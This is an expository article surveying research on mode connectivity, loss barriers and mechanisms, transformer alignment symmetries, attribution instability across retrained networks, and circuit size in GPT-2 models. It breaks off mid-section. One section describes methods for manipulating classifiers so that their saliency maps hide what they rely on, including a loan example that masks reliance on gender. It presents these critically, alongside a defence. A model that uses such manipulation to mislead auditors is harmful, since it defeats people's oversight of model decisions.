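To connect two trained networks θ₁ and θ₂, researchers add a third set of weights, θ₁₂, which bends the path between them:

$$\gamma(t)=\theta_{12}+(1-t)^2\,(\theta_1-\theta_{12})+t^2\,(\theta_2-\theta_{12}),\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

The halfway point is a quarter of each trained network plus half of θ₁₂. The two ends stay fixed during training. At each step, the researchers pick a random t, compute the loss of the network γ(t) on some examples and adjust θ₁₂ to lower it.

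A path needs spare capacity. In the earlier network with two relu units, every path from the original weights to the swapped ones reaches a loss of at least 0.5, however it bends. The input weight of unit 1 has to change sign on the way, and when it is zero, unit 2 would have to handle both inputs alone. A third, idle unit solves the problem:

1. Raise the idle unit's input weight to 1 while its output weight is still 0.
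2. Move the output weight from unit 1 to the idle unit, keeping their total at 1.
3. Turn unit 1's input weight from 1 to −1. This has no effect, because its output weight is now 0.
4. Let unit 1 take over from unit 2 in the same way, turn unit 2 round, and let it take over from the third unit.

The loss stays at 0 throughout. Lubana and colleagues rely on a theorem that generalises this for certain smooth activation functions. If every layer has at least one more unit than it needs for zero loss, a continuous zero-loss path connects any two solutions. This holds regardless of which cues the solutions use, so the theorem also covers two networks that use entirely different cues, but it doesn't guarantee that the path is simple.

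In practice, a path with one bend is often enough to join two networks at low loss, but some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that the two ImageNet networks Garipov and colleagues connected in 2018 came from the same pretrained model, so that curve did not join independent training runs.

### Mechanisms as shared invariances

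To say when two networks use the same mechanism, Lubana and colleagues treat each image as the product of independent attributes, such as shape and background. An intervention Aᵢ replaces attribute i with a random value α and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to the intervention if its loss on the dataset D stays the same on average:

$$L(D;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[L(A_i^{\alpha}(D);\theta)\big].$$

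Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

Despite its name, this definition of similarity concerns inputs, so it is closer to an attribution than to a circuit. Two networks that recognise shapes through entirely different circuits count as similar. The definition also ignores degree. If randomising the background lowers one network's accuracy by two points and another's by sixty, neither is invariant to the background, so the two can still count as similar.

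To test which cues a network relies on, one has to know the cues and be able to change each separately, which is rarely possible with photographs. Lubana and colleagues therefore added artificial cues to three datasets. In the first, they put a box of 3 × 3 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, at a position that indicated the correct class. In the second, based on CIFAR-100, the colour of the box indicated the first digit of the class number and its position indicated the second. In the third, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing that always came from the matching class.

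The researchers trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 image classifiers on images with and without the cues, and varied the share of training images that had a cue. Networks tend to learn the simplest cue that works, so those trained with cues came to depend on them. The researchers then tested every network on images with the right cue, no cue or a random cue, and on images that kept the cue but replaced the picture with one from another class.

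A random cue sharply reduced the accuracy of the networks trained with cues but did not affect the accuracy of those trained without them. The straight line between the two kinds of network had a loss barrier, even after the researchers reordered the hidden units to match the networks' activations, but a quadratic path between them had no barrier.

However, the networks along the curve did not all use the same mechanism. They responded differently to the altered images, and a path with low loss on one version of the data did not keep a low loss on the others. The claim "this network uses the box" is true at only one end of the curve, even though all the networks are mode-connected neighbours.

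### From a barrier to a mechanism

The conjecture is that two solutions are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path connects them. It applies to networks that ordinary training has brought to a low loss on the same data, and only after accounting for the architecture's symmetries. Without that last condition it is false, since swapping two hidden units creates a barrier between two copies of one function. Lubana and colleagues accounted only for reordering hidden units. They argued that other symmetries, such as rescaling, are unlikely to matter because ordinary training reaches very few of the solutions those symmetries generate.

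Their main evidence comes from training networks on images with cues and then fine-tuning them on clean images for 100 epochs (passes through the data). With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no barrier between the network before and after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the cue.

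Both changes also occurred at small learning rates when every image in the original training data had a cue. Those networks had learned nothing about the images themselves, so fine-tuning could not build on an existing mechanism.

So barriers and changes of mechanism occurred together. But a large learning rate also moves the weights farther, which could independently cause a barrier and erase the old mechanism. The experiments don't show whether the barrier and the change of mechanism are directly linked or are separate effects of that larger movement.

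The paper also proves, for networks with one hidden layer, that two networks that rely on cues of different complexity have a barrier between them under every reordering. This is the converse of the conjecture that a barrier implies a difference in cues.

The proof depends on which units are active. The network's output is the average of its ReLU units. As the weights move along a straight line, each unit's output for a given example changes linearly, except where the unit switches on or off and its output bends upwards. The average can only stay constant if none of the outputs bends, so two linearly connected networks must have the same units active for every training example. Cues of different complexity require different patterns of activity, so networks that rely on them cannot be linearly connected.

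Proving the conjecture itself would require showing that networks with the same invariances can always be given matching patterns of activity. The only evidence for it is a small experiment in which two networks trained on the same complex cue from different seeds became linearly connected after reordering.

### Creating a barrier on purpose

If a barrier indicates a different mechanism, one might get rid of an unwanted mechanism by forcing a barrier. Lubana and colleagues call this connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It starts from a network that relies on a cue and minimises the sum of three terms:

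$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_t\big|1-L_{\text{cue}}(\gamma(t))\big|+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|m_k^{\text{cue}}-m_k^{\text{clean}}\big\|^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second pushes the loss on images with cues towards 1 at γ(t), a point on the straight line between the new weights and the old ones, usually near the middle. For each of the K classes, the third brings the average activations in the last hidden layer for images with cues closer to those for images without them.

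The table shows test accuracy, in percent, for ResNet-18 networks whose original training data had cues in 60% of the images. Fine-tuning used 2,500 clean images.

| Dataset | Method | No cue | Right cue | Random cue | Swapped picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CBFT without the barrier term | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
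| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.4 | 99.2 | 12.8 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CBFT | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CBFT without the barrier term | 44.7 | 99.8 | 17.5 | 81.6 |
| Dominoes | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.4 | 96.8 | 43.8 | 56.1 |
| Dominoes | CBFT | 72.0 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 9.9 |
| Dominoes | CBFT without the barrier term | 77.1 | 94.9 | 63.2 | 32.7 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the network still followed the box on 83.4% of the images with a swapped picture. CBFT reduced this to about chance. CBFT worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the right cue still raised accuracy from 42.7% to 65.0%.

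The barrier term made a big difference on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the other terms accounted for most of the effect. Without the third term, some Dominoes networks learned to predict against the cue, with an accuracy of 74.2% with no cue and 40.4% with the correct cue. Forcing a barrier changed the mechanism in these networks, but not to the intended one.

CBFT gives the conjecture only modest support. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it also trains on images with cues, which could explain part of its advantage. The barrier term uses the straight line between the two networks' weights without first aligning their units, so in principle a network could satisfy it by relabelling its units.

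### Two groups of BERT models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found loss barriers between networks trained without a planted cue. They studied 100 runs of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

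Models can do well on MNLI by taking shortcuts. "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that only compares the words may conclude that it does. The diagnostic dataset HANS contains such examples. In its lexical-overlap test, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

Juneja and colleagues grouped the models using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. The ordinary barrier is 0 because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. But the loss at the third point is 0.08 higher than at the second and fourth, so the convexity gap is 0.08.

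Clustering by this measure put 12 of the 100 models in a separate group. The paper also reports the same analysis for 100 models that detect duplicate questions and 48 that judge whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, the table compares scores on an ordinary test and a diagnostic one: accuracy for MNLI, F1 for duplicate questions and a correlation coefficient for grammaticality. Higher is better for all three.

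| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| MNLI, lexical overlap | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Duplicate questions, reordered words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammaticality, ordinary | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| Grammaticality, unfamiliar sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The two MNLI clusters are almost equally accurate on ordinary examples but differ widely on lexical overlap, where none of the 12 models scored above about 16%. These models behave as if word order did not matter.

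The larger cluster tends to make a mistake that requires some awareness of syntax. "If the dog barked, the cat ran" contains the complete clause "the dog barked" but does not imply it. A model has to recognise the clause before it can wrongly infer it. The larger cluster's shortcut is therefore more sophisticated, but it still scores only 30% on lexical overlap, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

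The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. The clusters for duplicate questions differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic test, and the smaller cluster for grammaticality contains only one model.

Juneja and colleagues also checked whether reordering could explain the barriers. They applied the alignment methods from *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, and the best match they found left everything in its original place. They acknowledge that a better alignment might exist.

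It's also unclear whether the barriers are what matters, because the distance between two models' weights separated the strategies about as well as the convexity gap did. Ordinary barrier height did worse. Clusters based on it had an absolute correlation of 0.49 with performance on lexical overlap, compared with at least 0.65 for clusters based on the convexity gap.

More training doesn't necessarily bring the clusters together. Among the duplicate-question models, those near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into their own cluster.

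Curved paths gave much the same result as in the image experiments. Juneja and colleagues connected an MNLI model that relied on word overlap to one that relied on it less, using a curved path with nearly constant loss on ordinary examples. The loss on lexical-overlap examples peaked along that path. On straight lines between such models, the loss on ordinary examples peaked and the lexical-overlap loss did not.

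The RoBERTa results suggest that not every barrier reflects a difference in strategy. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but more pre-training. The barriers between its fine-tuned copies were about as large as BERT's, yet the copies did not form clear clusters, and they generally did better on lexical overlap.

### One region or several?

Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI with five seeds and found that models on the straight lines between the five fine-tuned models performed as well as those models or better. They also sampled random weighted averages of all five, which had a lower loss than the fine-tuned models in 88% of comparisons. Moving beyond the ends of the lines soon raised the loss.

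The region extended to related tasks. The average loss across several datasets of the same kind as MNLI was also low along lines between models fine-tuned on MNLI and models fine-tuned on another of these datasets.

These findings conflict less with Juneja and colleagues' clusters than they seem to, because those clusters were in BERT, and RoBERTa showed no clear ones in either study. Juneja and colleagues suggest that longer pre-training may explain the difference, but Kwok and colleagues found that more pre-training sometimes raised BERT's barriers, which makes that explanation less certain.

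The two studies also measured loss differently. Gueta and colleagues replaced the classification layer of every model, including the averaged ones, with a newly fitted layer before measuring the loss. Juneja and colleagues averaged the original classification layers along with the rest of the weights. A new layer can compensate for some of the damage that averaging does, which may be why only Juneja and colleagues found barriers in RoBERTa.

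Five seeds are also too few to rule out a small second cluster. If 12% of runs ended up in the second cluster, as with BERT on MNLI, all five runs would fall outside it 53% of the time.

Gueta and colleagues did not use diagnostic tests such as HANS. Models in one connected region could still rely on different shortcuts, as long as the shortcuts work on the test data.

### Aligning transformers before drawing the line

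The conjecture applies only to barriers that remain after alignment. In 2023, most researchers aligned networks by reordering their units. This isn't enough for transformers trained from different seeds, although Lubana and colleagues expected it to be.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) aligned networks by reordering the hidden units in each feed-forward layer, pairing up the attention heads, and rotating the whole residual stream. They first matched weights, which requires no data. They then adjusted the alignment to reduce the loss of networks 40% to 60% of the way along the line between the two networks' weights, which they call learned matching.

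They tested this on small vision transformers and on two small GPT-2-style language models, each with six layers and eight heads per layer. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
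| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

With reordering alone, the barrier between the language models was 1.58, which might have led someone to conclude that they used different mechanisms. Allowing rotations removed three-quarters of the barrier without changing what either model computes. Li and Shen's results for Pythia, from ordinary training runs on a much larger scale, are consistent with this.

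Learned matching paired heads and hidden units almost exactly as weight matching did, and nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. Researchers comparing circuits can use the pairing as a first guess about which head in one model to check against which head in the other, but the procedure pairs every head, even one with no real counterpart.

The set of allowed transformations also depends on how a model encodes the positions of words. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked this out for rotary encoding, which most current language models use. An attention head compares two words through the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Without rotary encoding, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the key matrix. Rotary encoding puts a rotation between them that depends on how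 far apart the words are:

$$W_Q\,R_{m-n}\,W_K^{\top}.$$

A transformation now cancels at every distance only if it commutes with all these rotations, which leaves only transformations that rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64.

Tran and colleagues then tested how much alignment lowers the barrier. In six-layer models, they reinitialised the first attention layer and retrained only that layer. Matching the order of the heads left 41% to 96% of the barrier. Also aligning the matrices inside each head reduced it to between 7% and 12% of its original height.

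When the researchers retrained entire models, aligned pairs were linearly connected only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text datasets, loss barriers remained for every seed and head ordering they tried.

This does not prove that those models have different mechanisms. Tran and colleagues explain that ruling out a connection would require knowing every symmetry of the full network and being certain the search had found the best alignment, and neither is currently possible for deep models. Their procedure also doesn't appear to search over rotations of the residual stream, which made a large difference for Theus and colleagues.

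So we can't really confirm that the conjecture's condition holds for a pair of large transformers. A barrier that remains after alignment is a reason to look for a difference in mechanism, but the cause may just be poor alignment.

### Why no barrier doesn't mean the same mechanism

A straight line without a barrier is easier to verify, because one can measure the loss along it. But the networks it connects can still use different mechanisms. In the equal-inputs model, such a line connects a network that uses only the first input to one that uses only the second. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that exceptions like this arise when two cues are equally simple, but they consider them unimportant in practice because a network trained on both cues would learn to use both.

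That argument seems too optimistic for networks trained from different seeds. In the equal-inputs model, each network keeps whatever preference it started with. Real networks are more complicated, but training doesn't always make them rely equally on equally good cues.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a recent finding that networks tend to become linearly connected without any alignment as they get wider. The explanation is that their layers use largely separate directions, so averaging the weights of two networks causes little interference between them. The merged network then behaves much like an ensemble of both. An ensemble can perform well even if its members rely on different cues, so this kind of connection is weak evidence that the networks share a mechanism.

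The barrier is also an average over all the data, so a low barrier can't show that the two models share circuits for rare behaviours. Suppose a circuit matters for one token in a thousand, and losing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2. Losing the circuit would then raise a merged network's average loss by only 0.002, far less than the 0.41 barrier that remained between Theus and colleagues' language models after their best alignment.

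Alignment may make this worse. According to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), earlier work found that weight matching reduces barriers by aligning the dominant singular vectors of the weight matrices, which are the directions in which each matrix has its strongest effect. If a circuit for a rare behaviour depends on weaker directions, matching the dominant ones could leave the circuit misaligned with little effect on the loss.

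A better test of a shared mechanism is to also measure the loss along the line on altered data, such as images with random cues or sentences with misleading word overlap. If the loss stays low on the altered data too, the networks share at least an invariance to that alteration. To find out whether they achieve it with the same components, one has to examine the components.

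## Input attributions after retraining a classifier

Because saliency maps need no alignment between networks, researchers can ask directly whether a retrained classifier still relies on the same inputs.

A retrained classifier's saliency maps could in principle be entirely different from the original's. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can give every input the same label yet have unrelated gradients. They also retrained hundreds of networks and found that the attributions disagreed badly on some datasets and only moderately on others.

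### Identical labels, arbitrary gradients

Suppose a network computes a score h(x) and labels each input by the sign of that score. Take any other function g that is continuous, piecewise differentiable and bounded above and below. It can be unrelated to the task. Black and colleagues build a new score ĥ that has the sign of h everywhere and the gradient of g almost everywhere:

1. Divide the input space into regions in which the original label stays the same.
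2. In each positive region, shift g up until it is above zero, using g − inf g + c for some positive constant c.
3. In each negative region, shift g down until it is below zero, using g − sup g − c.
4. Within a distance ε/2 of a boundary between regions, multiply the result by 2d/ε, where d is the distance to the boundary. The score then reaches 0 at the boundary, so the pieces join up.

Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so ĥ has exactly the same gradient as g outside the strips along the boundaries, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

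For example, if the label is the sign of x₁, g = sin x₂ and c = 0.1, then outside the strip the new score is sin x₂ + 1.1 when x₁ is positive and sin x₂ − 1.1 when it is negative. At the point (1, 1), the score's slope is 0 in x₁ and 0.54 in x₂, so a gradient map highlights only x₂, which never affects the label.

The map correctly describes how the score responds to small changes. It misses x₁ because x₁ matters only near the boundary. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the strip, and integrated gradients along it attribute about 1.1 to x₁ and 0.84 to x₂. So the theorem is a reason for caution about local slopes, and other attribution methods may be less vulnerable.

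The theorem also matches the two networks' labels but not their scores, so their confidence and loss can differ. But if the original network labels every example correctly, a large c and a narrow strip also bring the new network's loss close to 0.

### Hundreds of retrained networks

To see what ordinary training produces, Black and colleagues used five tabular and two image datasets. For each tabular dataset, they trained 500 networks that differed only in their random initial weights and another 500 that differed only in one training example. For each image dataset, they trained 200 of each kind. They compared gradient maps of the same test point between pairs of networks. As a baseline, they compared maps of different test points within one network.

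The first three results columns give the fraction of the five highest-scoring inputs that two maps share. The last column gives the fraction of test points on which at least two of the sampled networks, trained from different seeds, predicted different labels.

| Dataset | Different points, same network | Same point, new seed | Same point, one example changed | Labels differ somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
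| German credit risk | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 57.0% |
| Income | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 8.7% |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 6.0% |
| Warfarin dose | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 9.8% |
| Taiwanese credit default | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8.2% |
| Clothing images | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 6.1% |
| Colorectal tissue images | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 3.7% |

On German credit risk, two networks shared between one and two of their top five inputs on average. This is the paper's main example but not its most convincing, because the overlap is averaged over all test points, including those where the labels differ. If the overlap were zero on the 57% of points with some disagreement, the average overlap on the rest could be as high as 0.63.

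The seizure data are stronger evidence. These networks were about 98% accurate and disagreed on few labels, so even if the overlap were zero wherever the labels differed, it would average at most 0.13 where they agreed. The inputs are 178 successive moments of a brain recording, so neighbouring inputs probably carry similar information, and different networks may rely on different ones.

For income, by contrast, most of the top five inputs stayed in the top five when the seed changed. Changing one training example usually altered the attributions less than changing the seed, presumably because those networks started from the same weights. For the tissue classifiers, changing the seed had no more effect than changing an example, possibly because they were all fine-tuned from the same network, pre-trained on ImageNet.

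Computing a plain gradient involves no random step, so measurement noise can't explain these differences. It could explain differences found with some other attribution methods, such as LIME. In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) reran LIME on a fixed classifier with 100 inputs, and the runs shared only about 54% of their top eight features on average.

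### Averaging several training runs

One remedy is to average several networks and explain the average. Black and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on their main measures.

They also proposed selective ensembles, which give a label only when enough members vote for it. A statistical test compares the votes for the two most popular labels, and the ensemble abstains if the lead could be due to chance. At the 5% level, an ensemble of ten networks choosing between two labels needs a vote of at least nine to one. An ensemble of five always abstains, since even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. In the experiments, ensembles of ten never gave conflicting labels for the same point. They abstained on 3% to 6% of points for most datasets, but on 29% for German credit.

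The guarantee for selective ensembles applies only to their predicted labels and does not extend to attributions. Their attributions were more consistent where they abstained often, but this was partly because abstaining had removed the hardest points.

In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried to get the same benefit from fewer training runs. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights. They built ensembles of four networks, and enlarged some by adding copies with noise in the weights or networks from low-loss paths between the members. They computed attributions with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The table gives the probability that two explanations have the same top five inputs with the same signs.

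| Dataset | Single networks | Four averaged | With weight noise | With low-loss paths | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| German credit | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Income | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Credit card default | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borrower distress | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

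Some of the disagreement seems to come from small irregularities around each network's solution. On the home equity data, Ley and colleagues replaced each network with an average of 20 copies of itself, each with noise added to its weights. The overlap between networks' top five inputs, taking signs into account, rose from about 0.62 to 0.74, which removed about a third of the disagreement. Each average used only one training run, so the improvement did not come from combining runs.

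Agreement is a poor goal on its own, however. With more noise, the explanations sometimes became still more alike while accuracy fell.

### Networks altered to show a chosen explanation

A developer who wants to hide what a classifier relies on can search for a misleading neighbour deliberately. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers with an extra term in the loss:

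$$L_{\text{class}}(w)+\lambda\,L_{\text{map}}(w).$$

The second term rewards a chosen kind of saliency map. In one version, the maps highlighted the border of the picture whatever it contained. In another, the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" swapped places in images that contained both. The swap worked on about 95% of test images for VGG19 with LRP maps, but it failed on DenseNet121. Accuracy typically fell by about two percentage points.

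The altered networks seem to have kept their old way of classifying, although their maps no longer described it. When Heo and colleagues disturbed pixels in the order of importance given by the original map, the scores of an original DenseNet121 and its altered version fell almost identically. Disturbing pixels in the order given by the altered map lowered scores less than disturbing pixels at random.

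Adding random noise to the weights of an altered ResNet50 did not undo the manipulation either, so maps from nearby posterior samples would probably be misleading too. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, because a visually convincing change to its maps on VGG19 lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the network's five best guesses) by around 10 percentage points.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a stronger result than the one about labels. They assume that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space, where d is much smaller than D. Then, for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier with exactly the same outputs on that surface but a gradient map close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared error between the new gradient map and the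 target is at most d/D.

Training examples determine how the classifier's output changes along the surface where the data lie, but not in directions that leave it. Most directions leave the surface, and these account for most of the attribution map.

In their loan example, a classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is then 0 for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender now looks negligible.

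Anders and colleagues propose projecting each map onto the directions in which real data vary. In the loan example, this removes everything the bank added. Both classifiers then get the map (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), in which gender dominates again. The method depends on estimating those directions well. It also changes what the map measures, from how the score responds to each input separately to how it responds to changes that could occur in the data.

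### Why existence is not frequency

These theorems refute the idea that matching predictions guarantee matching attributions. They say nothing about how often training produces a mismatch.

In the loan example, ordinary training would almost never produce the bank's weights. As in the model with two equal inputs, gradient descent does not change the weights' component in the undetermined direction, here (0, 0.4, −1). That component normally starts small, and a penalty on large weights would shrink it further, so someone has to add the misleading component on purpose.

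Measuring how often attributions change by accident requires retraining networks and comparing their attributions. Even if networks trained without manipulation agree closely, a developer could still optimise a network to produce a particular attribution map.

### Rankings on which every good model agrees

When models give conflicting attributions, one can report only what the attributions have in common instead of averaging them. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) do this for the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given class whose loss is at most a chosen tolerance. They rank one input above another only if its attribution is larger in magnitude in every model in the set. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of inputs have no ranking.

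Suppose three models explain the same loan decision, and their attributions add up to the same total:

| Model | Loss | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0.102 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0.105 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

With a tolerance of 0.105, all three models count as good models. Income ranks above age in all three, so that ranking holds. Model B reverses the order of income and debt, and model C reverses the order of debt and age, so neither of those pairs has a ranking. The average attributions are 4.67 for income, 3.67 for debt and 1.67 for age, which would suggest a complete order despite these two reversals.

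Tightening the tolerance to 0.103 excludes model C, and debt then ranks above age. The consensus therefore depends on how much extra loss one allows.

Laberge and colleagues suggest that users could read an unranked pair as equally important. This is risky because, in the example, debt would then be equal to both income and age, although every model ranks income above age. It is safer to conclude only that the models don't establish which feature in the pair is more important.

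Their demonstration uses five small neural networks and a target in which the first two inputs have symmetrical roles. Four networks ranked the second input above the first, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked the first higher. Averaging across the networks would rank the second input above the first, whereas the partial order leaves the two unranked relative to each other. It still ranks both above the third input, and the third above an irrelevant fourth.

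Researchers can check whether a ranking holds across the whole set of models without training every one if the models are additive models, kernel ridge regressions or random forests. For neural networks, they can only check a sample. If 10% of retrained networks reverse a ranking, ten runs will still all preserve it about 35% of the time.

A useful consensus needs a limit on which models count, such as only those that a particular training recipe produces. Suppose it included every function that a very flexible network could compute. By the theorem of Anders and colleagues, for almost any ranking of gradients, that set would contain a function that reverses it, so the consensus would support hardly any claims.

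Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly correlated, no single ranking can order every pair, stay the same after retraining and agree with every equally good model. This is because equally good models can rank those inputs in opposite orders. One can have a complete ranking that is faithful to one model but may change after retraining, or a stable ranking with ties.

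One study found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Its main example is gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, so the figure is not a direct estimate for neural networks.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The tables from 2021 and 2023 don't show how much attributions disagree when the labels match, or which source of randomness is responsible. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) address both questions in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained groups of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. Within each group, they varied either one source of randomness (the initial weights, the order of the data or the units that dropout switched off) or all three. They compared two networks' attributions for an input only if both predicted the same class.

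Attributions still differed under that condition. On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the data order or dropout, and varying everything at once reduced it about as much as changing the initial weights alone. The pattern held for gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP. It also fits the model with two equal inputs. Fixing the initial weights would make the maps more reproducible, but the choice among equally good explanations would be just as arbitrary.

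The differences between sources of randomness were smaller on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement may be more likely there, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values. That seems doubtful, since two random selections of 10% overlap by 10% on average however many inputs there are. The image networks also had a different architecture, so the study doesn't show how much of the change came from the data and how much from the network.

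Image classifiers are not always stable under retraining. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained vision transformers on the same data distribution with three seeds and sorted them by what their image patches revealed. In one setting, the three seeds produced all three possible outcomes, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. The training data made some outcomes more likely but did not determine them.

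A claim about which image regions tend to matter across a dataset may survive retraining even when a claim about particular pixels does not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into regions, ranks the regions by their attribution and correlates the rankings between models trained for different purposes. For two image architectures, most of these correlations were highly stable across seeds, even though individual attribution maps can vary.

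The choice of attribution method can also change which networks look stable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) measured how much attribution maps changed when image classifiers went from transfer learning to fine-tuning. With one method, InceptionV3 was about as stable as DenseNet, but with another it was clearly less stable.

More training data may reduce disagreement between explanations. *Can we Agree?* (2023) found that explanations from equally good models became more alike as the sample grew, although better performance did not always bring closer agreement.

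## The indirect-object circuit in six GPT-2 models

Researchers can't compare circuits across retrained networks head by head, because the numbering of the heads is arbitrary. They can instead compare something that doesn't depend on the numbering, such as the number of heads needed to carry the answer to a task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this number in GPT-2 Small and five other models with the same architecture.

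### The task and the original circuit

The indirect-object task asks a model to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the right answer, because that name appears only once. In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this task in GPT-2 Small. Roughly, it has three stages (layers count from 0):

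1. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that John appears twice.
2. S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, bring this information to the end of the prompt and make later heads attend less to John, the subject (S) of the second clause.
3. Name-mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction.

### Swapping heads between two prompts

An interchange intervention tests whether a set of components carries a particular piece of information. He and colleagues used it as follows:

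1. Take the prompt above as the base prompt. The donor prompt is the same except that Mary gives the drink, so its right answer is John.
2. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the output of every head at the last word.
3. Run the model on the base prompt, but at the last word replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads S with the saved ones.
4. Count a success if the model now prefers John to Mary.

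The success rate μ_S is the share of prompt pairs on which this works. With no heads replaced it is close to 0, because the model answers the base prompt correctly. Replacing all 144 heads gives exactly the donor prompt's output, because both prompts end in the same word and only attention heads can bring in information from earlier words.

The circuit size at a threshold τ is the size of the smallest set whose success rate exceeds it:

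$$M_\tau=\min\{|S|:\mu_S>\tau\}.$$

Reordering a model's heads leaves this number unchanged, so researchers can compare it across networks without aligning them.

Circuit size covers less than the circuit of Wang and colleagues because the intervention acts only at the last word and leaves all the other heads running. Heads that detect the repeated name earlier in the prompt are therefore not counted. The intervention finds the smallest set of heads through which the answer can be changed, and a set of three is compatible with a circuit of 26.

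### Three heads or two

Stanford researchers trained the five other models using the same recipe but different random seeds. For each of the six models, He and colleagues picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs, which took 33.6 million interventions per model. A smaller set might have included heads outside the 14, so they also tested each model's 144 heads individually and in all 10,296 possible pairs.

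In the table, head 8.6 means head 6 in layer 8. The three middle columns give the highest success rate for any set of up to that many heads.

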